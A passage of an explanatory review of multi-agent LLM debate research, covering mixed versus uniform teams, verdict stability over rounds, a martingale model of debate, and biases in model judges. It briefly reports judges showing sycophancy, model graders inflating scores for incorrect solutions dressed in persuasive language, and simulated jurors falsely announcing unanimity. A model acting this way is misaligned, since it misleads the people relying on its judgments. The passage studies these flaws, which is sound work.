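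The logic-puzzle study partly separates the effect of strength from the effect of variety, because Wu, Li and Li first tested every model alone and sorted the models by accuracy. A mixed team of three strong models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did better than a uniform team of three copies of GPT-5 nano, a result they describe as a modest but consistent gain from diversity. Mixed teams with only one strong member did worse than the all-strong mixture. However, the uniform team and the all-strong mixture are only loosely matched in strength, since "strong" covers a range of accuracies and the other two models could each be better at these puzzles than GPT-5 nano.

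Their regression analysis gives some support to the idea that disagreement is useful. Among teams with similar initial accuracy, those that began without a clear majority scored about 8.5 points higher on final role accuracy. The members' accuracy before the debate was still the strongest predictor. Larger teams also did better, but the researchers enlarged a team by adding the strongest available model, so size and strength again changed together.

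Debate itself appears to help much more in these puzzles than in the other studies. With four characters, the share of puzzles solved rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it. Much of that gain could come from extra thinking time. Each agent proposes a full solution, argues and then reconsiders once for each character, and finally gives a full solution again. That makes ten responses per agent instead of one. A supervisor such as GPT-5 also decides whenever the agents cannot agree about a character. Without a control that has the same number of responses and the same supervisor, it is hard to tell how much the discussion contributed.

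Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, provide the cleanest comparison of mixed and uniform teams, although their real interest is in how a debate should end. They ran uniform teams of Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4, and mixed teams that combined all three. These are the results for seven agents on 100 difficult questions with ten possible answers each, averaged over five runs:

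| Team of seven | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 only | 53.8% |
| All three models | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.1 only | 47.0% |
| Phi-4 only | 45.0% |

The three uniform teams average 48.6%. The mixed team beats that average by 2.4 points but falls 2.8 points short of the best uniform team, so it shows no complementarity. It also scores below a single Qwen-2.5 agent, which reached 51.4%. At best, mixing reduces the risk of choosing a weak model for someone who hasn't tested the three separately.

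The decision rule in this experiment uses entropy, a measure of how widely the agents' answers are spread. If a share $p_i$ of the agents supports answer $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is zero when everyone agrees. The debate stops when $H$ falls below a threshold that depends on the number of agents and the number of possible answers, and the most popular answer wins. For seven agents and ten possible answers, the formula puts the threshold at about 2.08. A split of three, two and two has an entropy of only 1.56, so the debate ends there, with three votes out of seven deciding the answer. In fact, it continues only if the agents support at least five different answers.

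This rule is therefore close to a vote on the first answers, yet Bilgin and colleagues found that with seven agents it was more accurate than waiting for a majority or for unanimity. The differences between rules were often small, but the result fits the other evidence that most of a team's value comes from its members' independent answers.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* seems to have a similar ranking of mixed and uniform teams, though it does not present its results this way. Eight of its 19 models count as strong, judging by their scores when working alone. In debates on the four tasks with automatic scoring, uniform teams of these eight average 91.2%, and the best uniform team, made up of Qwen3.5-27B, reaches 94.5%. Mixed teams of strong models reach 93.7%, again above the uniform average and below the best uniform team. This comparison assumes that each strong model appeared about equally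 often in the mixed teams. One model's poor arithmetic also lowers the uniform average by more than a point.

The study reports 19 cases in which a mixed team beat its best member by 10 points or more, all with weak or middling models on questions that test knowledge. These gains may come from voting rather than from models that complement each other, because the best member worked alone and a model can gain just as much by voting with itself. On the academic questions, LFM2.5-8B scored 61% alone and 79% by voting among nine of its own answers. To show that the other models helped, a mixed team would have to beat a vote among nine answers from its best member.

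### Several models on one side

Few experiments have put different models on the same side of an adversarial debate. One that did is *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to detect scientific content in tweets. It tests three formats. In the first, two models argue for opposite labels and a third judges. In the second, several models work together on each side. In the third, a council of models led by a chair discusses the tweet and tries to reach a consensus.

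The council did best on the development data, so they entered it. For this task, then, different models were more useful when they looked for an answer together than when they defended one as a team. But the first two formats differ in both the number and variety of models on each side, and the score measured the accuracy of the final label. A mixed side could become more persuasive without making the label more accurate, especially if the opposing side is also mixed and gains just as much.

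## Do more rounds make the outcome more stable?

A longer debate may well make a verdict more repeatable, but Siedler's figures are too sparse to establish this, and in other studies extra rounds have often moved language models away from correct answers. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "stable" for several different properties:

| Question | How to test it | Why a good result can mislead |
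|---|---|---|
| Does the same case get the same verdict again? | Run the whole trial several times | A judge who always convicts is perfectly repeatable |
| Does the same trial get the same verdict again? | Show the judge the same arguments several times | New arguments might have changed the verdict |
| Do the agents stop changing position? | Count changes of vote between rounds | They may be giving in to the majority |
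| Is the verdict correct? | Compare it with a known answer | Few disputes have one |

Siedler's courtroom can provide evidence on only the first two questions, because his advocates never change sides and his ten invented disputes have no correct verdict.

### From 23% to 8%

Siedler writes that "re-evaluating identical cases" reversed the verdict 23% of the time after one round of argument and 8% of the time after three. Suppose that each run of a case returns the rarer of its two verdicts with probability $p$. Two runs differ if one returns the rarer verdict and the other returns the common one, in either order, so the reversal rate is

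$$2p(1-p).$$

A rate of 23% corresponds to a $p$ of about 13%, and a rate of 8% to about 4%, so the favoured side would win about 87 out of 100 one-round trials and about 96 out of 100 three-round trials.

More lopsided verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. If the favoured side should have lost, the extra rounds in this example would reduce the share of correct verdicts from 13% to 4%.

The calculation also treats all cases alike. An 8% average could come from ten cases that are each nearly settled, or from eight whose verdicts never change and two that return the rarer verdict 28% of the time. The outcomes of those two cases would be unstable despite the low average.

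Siedler doesn't say how many trials he repeated. The smallest sample that could produce both percentages is 13 comparisons at each length, with three reversals after one round and one reversal after three rounds. That would be very weak evidence of a fall. With 100 comparisons at each length, the fall would be about three times its standard error and hard to attribute to chance.

He also doesn't say which conditions he compared. His only one-round condition has a single DeepSeek advocate on each side, while the three-round conditions also include teams and Gemini. He reports that DeepSeek gives more stable verdicts, so adding Gemini trials would probably have raised the three-round rate. Adding teams could have raised or lowered it.

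He also claims that the gains level off after five rounds while repetition increases, so he recommends about three. He shows no data for this. None of his seven conditions has more than three rounds, and he lists the experiment with one to ten rounds only as a proposal. Some levelling off would be unsurprising anyway, because a rate that has already reached 8% cannot fall much further.

### Rejudging the same trial

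Siedler separately gave a random subset of trials to three new runs of the judge and reports that their verdicts agreed more than 85% of the time. If this is the agreement between any two runs, they would disagree on less than 15% of trials. If it is the share of trials on which all three runs agreed, two runs would disagree on less than 10% of trials on average, because one of the three pairs still agrees when the verdict is split.

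Both limits are higher than the 8% reversal rate, which is odd. A full rerun includes a new judgment as well as new arguments, so for the same cases it should change the verdict at least as often as rejudging does. The figures could be consistent if, for example, the judges' actual agreement is 95%, which also "exceeds 85%", or the random subset contains many one-round trials.

Siedler may also have measured the 8% reversal rate by showing the judge old trials again, since he uses the word "re-evaluate" for both tests. The fall from 23% to 8% would then mean that the judge is more consistent when it rereads longer trials. It would not show that new arguments about the same case lead to the same verdict, which is what most people would want from a stable court.

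### The three-round advantage in the ratings

Siedler's other evidence for longer debates is that three-round conditions have the highest average Elo ratings. But both Gemini conditions have three rounds, and Gemini's top traits have much higher ratings than DeepSeek's. Leaving Gemini out removes nearly all of the advantage:

| Rounds | Prosecution, all conditions | Prosecution, DeepSeek only | Defence, all conditions | Defence, DeepSeek only |
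|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1706.0 | 1706.0 | 1547.3 | 1547.3 |
| 2 | 1687.9 | 1687.9 | 1556.0 | 1556.0 |
| 3 | 1739.2 | 1692.4 | 1725.3 | 1565.2 |

For DeepSeek, the prosecution's average is 13.6 points lower after three rounds than after one, and the defence's is 17.9 points higher. The defence's small rise comes from teams, which were not tested with one round. Among single defenders, the best trait's rating falls slightly with each extra round. All these differences are well within the random variation of a single rating.

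Even a real difference would not have shown that longer debates are better, because these averages measure only the gap between the best trait and the others.

### Why a longer trial might settle the verdict

The simplest explanation for a falling reversal rate is averaging. In the assault case, each side makes two arguments between its opening and its summary in a one-round trial and six in a three-round trial, so one poor speech can more easily decide the outcome of the shorter trial.

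Suppose each round pushes the judge towards the favoured side by the same average amount, with independent random variation in each round, and the verdict follows the total. A reversal rate of 23% after one round then means the average push is 1.11 times the standard deviation. Over three rounds the average total triples but its standard deviation grows only by $\sqrt{3}$, so the ratio rises to 1.93 and the reversal rate falls to about 5%. Averaging could therefore produce a fall at least as large as the one Siedler reports, even if the advocates never adapted to each other.

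In real debates, each round depends on the ones before it. An advocate who repeats an earlier point adds little to the total, and Liu and colleagues' persona debates suggest that appeals often weaken as a debate goes on. A new rebuttal can instead reopen a question that seemed settled, and in Siedler's trials that rebuttal may rest on an invented fact.

Siedler's judge reads only the summaries, which could make verdicts more repeatable by hiding differences between runs. After three rounds, both sides have probably raised all the obvious points, so their summaries may look much the same in every run, even if the exchanges differed. One-round summaries might depend more on which points the advocates happened to raise.

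### Small differences that grow

Extra rounds can instead magnify small differences when agents respond to a long shared history. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. In one set of experiments, they removed all randomness, so that a rerun produced an identical discussion. They gave each committee 20 versions of the same scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine that differed only in formatting.

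The discussions diverged, and the committees often reached different final decisions. The different wordings had some effect even when the agents judged the scenario once without discussion, but discussion tended to increase it.

A second set of experiments is more relevant to mixed teams. Shimao and colleagues repeated the same discussion through commercial services, with the temperature at 0 to keep randomness low. After each round they measured how far apart the runs were in their average preferences among three policies, and they estimated the rate at which this distance grew. For one scenario they published all four combinations of roles and models:

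| Committee | Growth rate per round | Implied growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, different roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, different roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles and mixing models each made the committee's runs diverge faster, but doing both was no worse than assigning roles alone. Across all 12 scenarios, the committee with one model and no roles was usually the most stable. The growth rates don't show how far apart the runs ended, since a distance that starts very small can grow quickly and still be small.

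Shimao and colleagues reduced the number of earlier arguments the agents could see from 15 to 3, which slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where they tried this. Siedler's protocol shows each advocate only the opponent's previous argument. If its verdicts really do become more repeatable with more rounds, this short memory may be one reason, and a courtroom with a full transcript might behave differently.

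A follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), traced the effect to single words by slightly altering the internal state of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, while it was writing one agent's message. When the model's two best candidates for the next token were almost tied, the text changed within ten tokens in 11.8% of 5,120 attempts, compared with none of 2,560 attempts when one candidate was far ahead.

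Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let the discussion continue from 15 of the altered messages. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only three ended with a different decision. Sixteen unaltered continuations reproduced the original exactly. Because the researchers selected messages that had already changed, three out of 15 doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. The three cases do show that a change of a word or two can still reverse the result, so an identical rerun is weak evidence of stability.

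### A model of debate with no expected gain

The theory that Choi and colleagues developed for cooperative debate explains how agents can settle down without becoming more accurate. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. If answer 1 is correct, $\alpha_k$ is the weight on answer $k$ and $c_k$ is the number of agents that have just given it, the agent's new belief in the correct answer is

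$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\alpha_1 + c_1}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + c_k)}.$$

Suppose that five agents all start with a weight of 2 on the correct answer and 1 on a wrong one. Each is right with probability 2/3, so on average 10/3 of the five answers are correct. The expected belief after one round is

$$\frac{2 + 10/3}{3 + 5} = \frac{2}{3},$$

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value.

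The agents' belief does change within an individual debate. There is a 13% chance that all five agents answer correctly, which raises their belief to 7/8, and a 16% chance that exactly two do, which lowers it to 1/2. Later rounds change it less because five new answers make up a smaller share of the growing total. The belief therefore settles at a level that depends on chance in the early rounds.

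Choi and colleagues relate this to Pólya's urn, a classic problem. An urn starts with two green balls and one red. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of green balls eventually stops changing much, and its average over many urns is 2/3. But in a quarter of the urns, most of the balls end up red.

Debate can make the group's decision less repeatable in this model. Before any discussion, a majority of the five agents is right 79.0% of the time. After one round, it is right 75.7% of the time, because the agents have all seen the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. The chance that two runs give different majority answers rises from 33% to 37%, although the average agent is exactly as accurate as before.

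The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it can see. This is true if the agents are identical and all see one another, but it is generally false for a mixed team. For example, if one agent starts with a belief of 0.9 in the correct answer and another with 0.5, and each has a total weight of 10, their expected beliefs after one round are 0.87 and 0.53. The average is still 0.7. Choi and colleagues show that a mixed team's collective belief is a martingale when everyone sees everyone and all members have the same total weight.

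A more questionable assumption is that agents only count answers, so that a careful proof has the same influence as a lucky guess. *When Debate Helps* (2026) therefore treats the martingale as a baseline that real debates can depart from. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions, including that at least one agent's first response fits the truth better than any alternative.

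Other researchers have tried to give the process an upward drift. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models so that their own criticism of what they read tends to favour the correct answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents share confidence scores, which produces an upward drift if the scores are higher for correct answers. The paper also starts debates from a more diverse set of answers. This improves the initial chance of success but adds no drift in later rounds, so in this model the benefit of variety doesn't depend on having more rounds.

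### What happens to accuracy in real debates

Choi and colleagues tested the theorem by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy barely changed on medical questions (80.2% after both the first and fifth rounds) and rose slightly on commonsense questions, from 82.3% to 83.4%. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is a large drop for a neutral process, though the benchmark has only 126 questions.

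These figures also begin after the first exchange, and some of the biggest changes seem to happen before then. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the five debaters averaged 54.0% after one round. "Flat" therefore fairly describes many later rounds, but not the whole debate.

A more direct test restarted the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same point. The average accuracy of the five continuations was within 2.3 percentage points of the starting accuracy in all six comparisons and slightly higher in five of them, so there is no sign of downward drift here. Each agent in these debates saw only some of the others, which may explain the difference.

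Extra rounds also lowered the accuracy of the final vote. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen debates in which all agents saw each other's responses scored 73.8% after two rounds, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 69.3%, 67.9% and 67.6%. Mixing personas did not prevent the decline. On grade-school mathematics, a team of an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer fell from 80.3% after two rounds to 74.3% after five, while a vote without discussion scored 93.7%.

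Making the agents less likely to change their answers improved the results. In one variant, any agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority had to keep it. After five rounds of debate between Qwen agents, this rule raised the average from 70.8% to 75.2%, which was still below the 76.9% from voting without discussion.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied debates between stronger and weaker models. They built teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and compared a vote on the initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Some mixed teams became much less accurate. For example, the accuracy of a team with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on academic questions. A team with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same questions.

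Wynn and colleagues emphasise the harm that weaker members can do, but their results for uniform teams are about as poor. These are the average changes in accuracy after debate:

| Teams | Commonsense questions | Academic questions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uniform teams | −3.4 points | −4.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Seven mixed teams | −3.4 points | −3.2 points | +0.4 points |

Each of the three models fills a third of the places in both groups, so the comparison is fair in that important respect. In this experiment, then, mixing models did not cause the damage from debate and did little to prevent it. The models are old and small by current standards, and stronger ones may abandon correct answers less often. Scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, changed by less than a point on every task.

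Conformity seems to be part of the problem. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else agreed with it, and those that had resisted in the first round were more likely to give in during the second. Wynn and colleagues also found more switches from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That alone is weak evidence of harm, since a group that starts with mostly correct answers has more of them to lose. The researchers told agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong.

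Not all models change their answers so readily. Wu and colleagues found that, in their logic puzzles, an agent in the minority was more likely to keep a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. They interpret this as a bias towards an agent's initial position when it faces no pressure from a majority.

### Votes that keep changing and votes that hardly move

In *NomicLaw*, a simulation of lawmaking, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave groups of models a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one of the proposals, possibly its own. Agents in mixed groups, where each ran on a different model, changed their vote between consecutive rounds 72% of the time, compared with 43% in uniform groups.

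The mixed groups had ten members and the uniform ones five, so agents in the mixed groups had more proposals to choose from. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because agents that voted at random would change their vote 90% of the time in a group of ten and 80% in a group of five, a much smaller difference. Self-voting may explain more of it. Copies of Llama 2 voted for themselves 87% of the time in uniform groups, and an agent that always votes for itself never changes its vote.

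A changed vote also doesn't necessarily mean a changed mind, because the agents write new proposals in every round. An agent may switch colleagues but support the same idea, or vote for the same colleague twice but support two different rules. Agents returned a vote to someone who had just supported them 16% of the time in mixed groups and 45% in uniform ones. But the winning coalition's membership changed about equally often in both, in 39% of consecutive rounds in mixed groups and 36% in uniform ones. Hota and Jokinen ran each uniform group only once per dilemma and treat its results as descriptive.

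At the other extreme, agents may hardly change their votes at all. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, recreated the jury from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. Each agent had the persona of one of the film's jurors. Ersoz ran the jury three times in each of three conditions with GPT-4o and again with Llama-4-Scout. These are the average numbers of vote changes per run:

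| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors start with the film's votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Jurors choose their own first vote | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Film's votes, plus an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 juries did not reach a unanimous verdict. The other, a Llama jury whose members had chosen their own first votes, acquitted the defendant. If a deadlock counts as an outcome, two runs of the same condition had different outcomes in only 11% of the possible comparisons. This is close to Siedler's three-round reversal rate, but here the outcomes were repeatable because jurors would not change their votes.

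The personas probably contributed to the deadlocks. Each persona described the juror's biases and favourite arguments and, in two of the conditions, assigned a first vote. An agent that faithfully plays an angry, certain man should be hard to persuade. Every jury had the same mixture of personas, so the experiment can't show whether a uniform jury would have agreed more often.

Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because it had heavier training from human feedback. He compared only two models, which differ in many other ways, so this is little more than a guess. He stopped a deliberation after three consecutive votes without a change. The jurors voted every 12 turns, so a deliberation could end after 36 turns, or about three per juror. Some of the deadlocks might have broken later, as they did in the film.

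The jurors' statements were a poor guide to whether they had settled. Some agents, particularly those running on Llama, falsely announced that the jury was unanimous, and some added stage directions or wrote "THE END". Ersoz avoided counting these as verdicts by asking every juror for a separate vote.

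## How much of the result comes from the judge?

A win rate measures how a team does before a particular judge. A judge with a steady bias gives repeatable verdicts, so rerunning a trial before the same judge can't show how much the bias contributed to the result. Suppose a team of three quantitative advocates wins 60% of its cases before one judge and 45% before another, while a mixed team wins 50% before the first and 55% before the second. An experimenter who used only the first judge would conclude that mixing styles hurts, and one who used only the second would conclude that it helps.

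In Siedler's courtroom, the judge always ran on the same model as the advocates, and he leaves other judges, including human ones, to future work. His experiment therefore can't show exactly how much of the result comes from the judge. Other experiments suggest that it could be a lot. In one, two judges running on different models read the same arguments, and the biggest gap between two advocates was 63% to 37% with one judge and 90% to 10% with the other.

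### Fifteen hard cases and twenty judges

Oisin Suttle and David Lillis ran that experiment for *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which extends a paper they first released in April 2026. They wanted legal questions on which competent experts disagree, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

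Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, working only from the facts and the central legal question. It then wrote five more for each side using a summary of the arguments from the real case. This produced 1,200 arguments. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument for each party, written by two different advocates and placed in random order, and named the winner. The 20 judges were large and small models, most tested with both more and less reasoning. Each judge decided the same 1,200 trials, for a total of 24,000 decisions.

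These cases have no agreed answer, so Suttle and Lillis couldn't score the judges for accuracy. Instead, they used the fact that every advocate argued for randomly chosen sides. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half of its trials. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

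If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 of 100 trials, the judge's score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The score is the distance between the win rate and an even split, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Averaged over all six pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and about 0.20. Suttle and Lillis summarise this as the stronger advocate typically winning 58% to 71% of the time, although the highest score in their table corresponds to 70%. The lowest scores reflect a good deal of chance. The formula counts a gap in either direction as persuasion, so with about 100 trials per pair, a judge who tossed a coin would be expected to score about 0.04 instead of zero.

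One of the 20 judges, DeepSeek-reasoner 3.1, is closely related to a judge in the courtroom study and may be the same model. It was among the most persuadable judges, with a score of 0.185 when the advocates had only the facts. In its most lopsided pairing, the better advocate won 87% of the time. Siedler's advocates were probably more evenly matched, because they all ran on one model and their prompts differed by only a word or two.

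### Swapping the parties

Suttle and Lillis then showed the judges the same trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the two parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed the verdict in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. It changed 24% of verdicts for DeepSeek-reasoner, which also chose whichever party came first 57% of the time. By the figures in the table, seven judges leaned significantly towards one position, two towards the first party and five towards the second.

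Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model's output is partly random. When DeepSeek-reasoner decided the cases without reading any arguments, it gave its usual answer 88% of the time. If all the cases were equally uncertain, two such runs would disagree 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%, of the time. If the uncertainty came entirely from a few cases where either answer was equally likely, the runs would disagree 12% of the time. Reversing the order may therefore have added from 3 to 12 percentage points. A better control would have shown the judge the same arguments twice in the same order.

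How much order matters also depends on the task. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid and the climate, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. A small Qwen model was less sensitive to the order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that when judges compared ordinary chatbot answers, their bias towards an answer because of its position was at most 0.04, while their bias towards a style of writing ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

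In the courtroom study, the prosecution argues first on every issue and the defence replies, so nobody can separate the effect of a role from the effect of speaking order. Siedler also doesn't specify which side's summary the judge reads first. If the judge reads the prosecution's first and tends to favour the first summary, as DeepSeek-reasoner does, every prosecutor would gain a few extra wins.

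Comparisons between two defence teams are safer because both teams speak at the same point in the order. Even so, the order could favour some styles. A defender who introduces a new figure in the last reply leaves the prosecution no chance to dispute it before the summaries. This might help explain why the quantitative trait comes first so much more often for the defence than for the prosecution, though Siedler's data can't be used to test this.

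### Two ways to be hard to persuade

A judge may be hard to persuade because it has formed its own view of the case, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and so gives the better advocate no advantage. Either kind of judge would get a low score on the formula above.

To tell them apart, Suttle and Lillis gave the judges one-sided arguments. They first asked each judge to decide a case without hearing from anyone. They then asked again, this time with a GPT-5.1 argument for the party that had lost. Four judges show the range of results:

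| Judge | Persuadability with two advocates | Changed verdict after a one-sided argument | Changed verdict when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.110 | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 82% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 0.185 | 74% | 24% |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns, because Google had withdrawn the older model.)

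In the one-sided test, where the judge saw only one advocate's argument, Gemini usually kept its own view, while GPT-5 nano accepted almost any argument. With two advocates, both judges look about equally hard to persuade, but GPT-5 nano seems to have found the two arguments equally convincing and chosen more or less at random. A mixed team and a uniform team would probably get similar results from such a judge, even if their abilities differed greatly.

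The wording of the test also affects how often a judge changes its verdict. Claude Sonnet changed its verdict 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the new argument, but 55% of the time when the conversation also contained its own earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A trial with two opposing advocates largely avoids the problem because there is no single user to agree with.

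DeepSeek-reasoner was easily swayed and distinguished clearly between advocates. This is mildly reassuring for the courtroom study, since a judge of this kind responds to what advocates write. However, DeepSeek-reasoner significantly favoured one party in 8 of the 15 appeals, whoever was arguing. If Siedler's ten cases are similar, about half of them may have had a clear favourite, and the differences between traits would depend mostly on the other cases.

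### What the persuasive arguments had in common

A strong advocate might win by thinking of points that a weaker one misses, or by presenting the same points better. Suttle and Lillis reasoned that if thinking of new points decided the result, the gap between advocates should narrow once they all had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. DeepSeek-reasoner's score fell from 0.185 to 0.158, so most of the difference between advocates remained. The remaining difference may not come from style, because an advocate with 300 words still has to choose which points to use and how to connect them to the facts.

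Suttle and Lillis also compared countries. Language models are probably most accurate on American law and least accurate on Irish law, so a judge that responds to legal content should be better at identifying a good argument in an American case. Persuadability was higher for the American cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the differences between countries were significant in only 13, and DeepSeek-reasoner did not follow the pattern. Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content has some influence, but they can't say how much it matters relative to rhetorical form.

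The effect of making more arguments varied by judge. All four Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more arguments, by as much as 59% to 41%. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer, and DeepSeek-reasoner showed no clear preference. A team that adds a new kind of argument to each speech might therefore do well with one judge and badly with another.

The most relevant result for mixed teams is that submissions with at least two types of argument won slightly more often than expected before 15 of the 20 judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the first, last and main argument in each submission as relying on the wording of the law, its purpose, its fit with the wider legal system, or precedent. The effect was significant for only three judges, but one of them was DeepSeek-reasoner (p = 0.002), before which varied submissions won 3.8% more often than expected. Since roughly a quarter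 of all submissions used a single type, this implies a win rate of about 52% for varied submissions and 44% for the others.

This is a point in favour of coverage, the idea that different appeals settle different doubts. But Suttle and Lillis observed the variety rather than assigning it, so a party with several kinds of argument available may simply have had the better case. They urge the same caution about another finding, that submissions based mainly on the law's wording did better than those based on its purpose, because advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them. The labels are also rough, matching the researchers' own between 50% and 70% of the time on a sample of 50 submissions. And a single advocate wrote each varied submission, so the result does not support using a team.

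### When the judge runs on the advocates' model

Model judges tend to prefer text from their own model. This preference is hard to measure because a judge that scores its own answers highly may be right about them, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having different judges rank the same text. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. If the other seven judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is two places.

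All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the average bias fell very slightly, so the judges were probably responding to something in the writing rather than to the model's name.

Not all judges favor models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and LLaMA judges gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.80 and 2.63 percentage points higher than other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave the model from its own family a win rate 2.78 points lower.

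In Siedler's courtroom, this kind of preference can't favour one side as a whole, because both sides run on the judge's model, but it could still favour particular traits. If the judge favours the plain, orderly prose that its model writes by default, a quantitative or methodical advocate may stay close to that style, while a folksy one has to depart from it. The quantitative trait would then have an advantage that could disappear with another judge. A mixed team would also be at a disadvantage, since most of its members would be writing in styles the judge favours less. Siedler acknowledges that his judges may favour language like their own.

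Because Gemini was both debater and judge in its trials, it is also hard to interpret the finding that it responds more than DeepSeek to rhetorically rich traits. Gemini may favor charismatic speeches more when judging, or it may write better ones when debating.

Length can also influence a judge. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after controlling for which model wrote it. But in *Judging the Judges*, only three of the five models preferred longer answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Siedler asks all his agents to be "super concise" but doesn't report how long their summaries were. If the word "quantitative" leads to longer summaries than the word "folksy", some of the quantitative advantage could come from length.

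The summaries are a more basic problem for a test of mixed teams, because Siedler doesn't specify which team member writes the summary that the judge reads. If the charismatic member writes it, the judge sees the quantitative member's arguments only in the charismatic member's style. A mixed team might still benefit from the range of its arguments, but the judge would miss much of the contrast between its speakers.

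### Can rhetoric raise a score?

Siedler relies on the words "fair" and "ethical" in the prompt to keep the judge impartial, but research on grading suggests that such instructions only partly work. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave model judges incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, with and without added persuasive language. The mathematics was identical, so a fair judge would have given both versions the same score. Persuasion swayed all 14 judges to some degree and raised scores by up to 8% on average. Warning the judges about persuasion reduced the effect but did not remove it.

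Hwang and colleagues based their seven techniques on Aristotle's division of persuasion into logic, emotion and credibility, which Siedler's archetypes also draw on. They report detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, or 24 combinations. Suggesting that a high score would be consistent with the judge's past decisions raised the score in 22 of them. An appeal to pity raised it in only 7, and it lowered the average score given by Qwen2.5-72B on all six sets. An emotional advocate may therefore do worse than a neutral one with some judges. Similarly, defendants' statements in Wu's simulated juries often led to harsher verdicts.

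Most of the changes were small. For Qwen2.5-72B, the appeal to consistency added between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a five-point scale. A change that small might not matter much in grading, but it can reverse the verdict in a close case because a verdict has only two possible values.

Combining several techniques increased the bias further, but mixing styles may not be the reason, since a combination presumably contains more persuasive language than any one technique does. A test of whether variety helped would compare the combination with the same amount of text using only the strongest technique.

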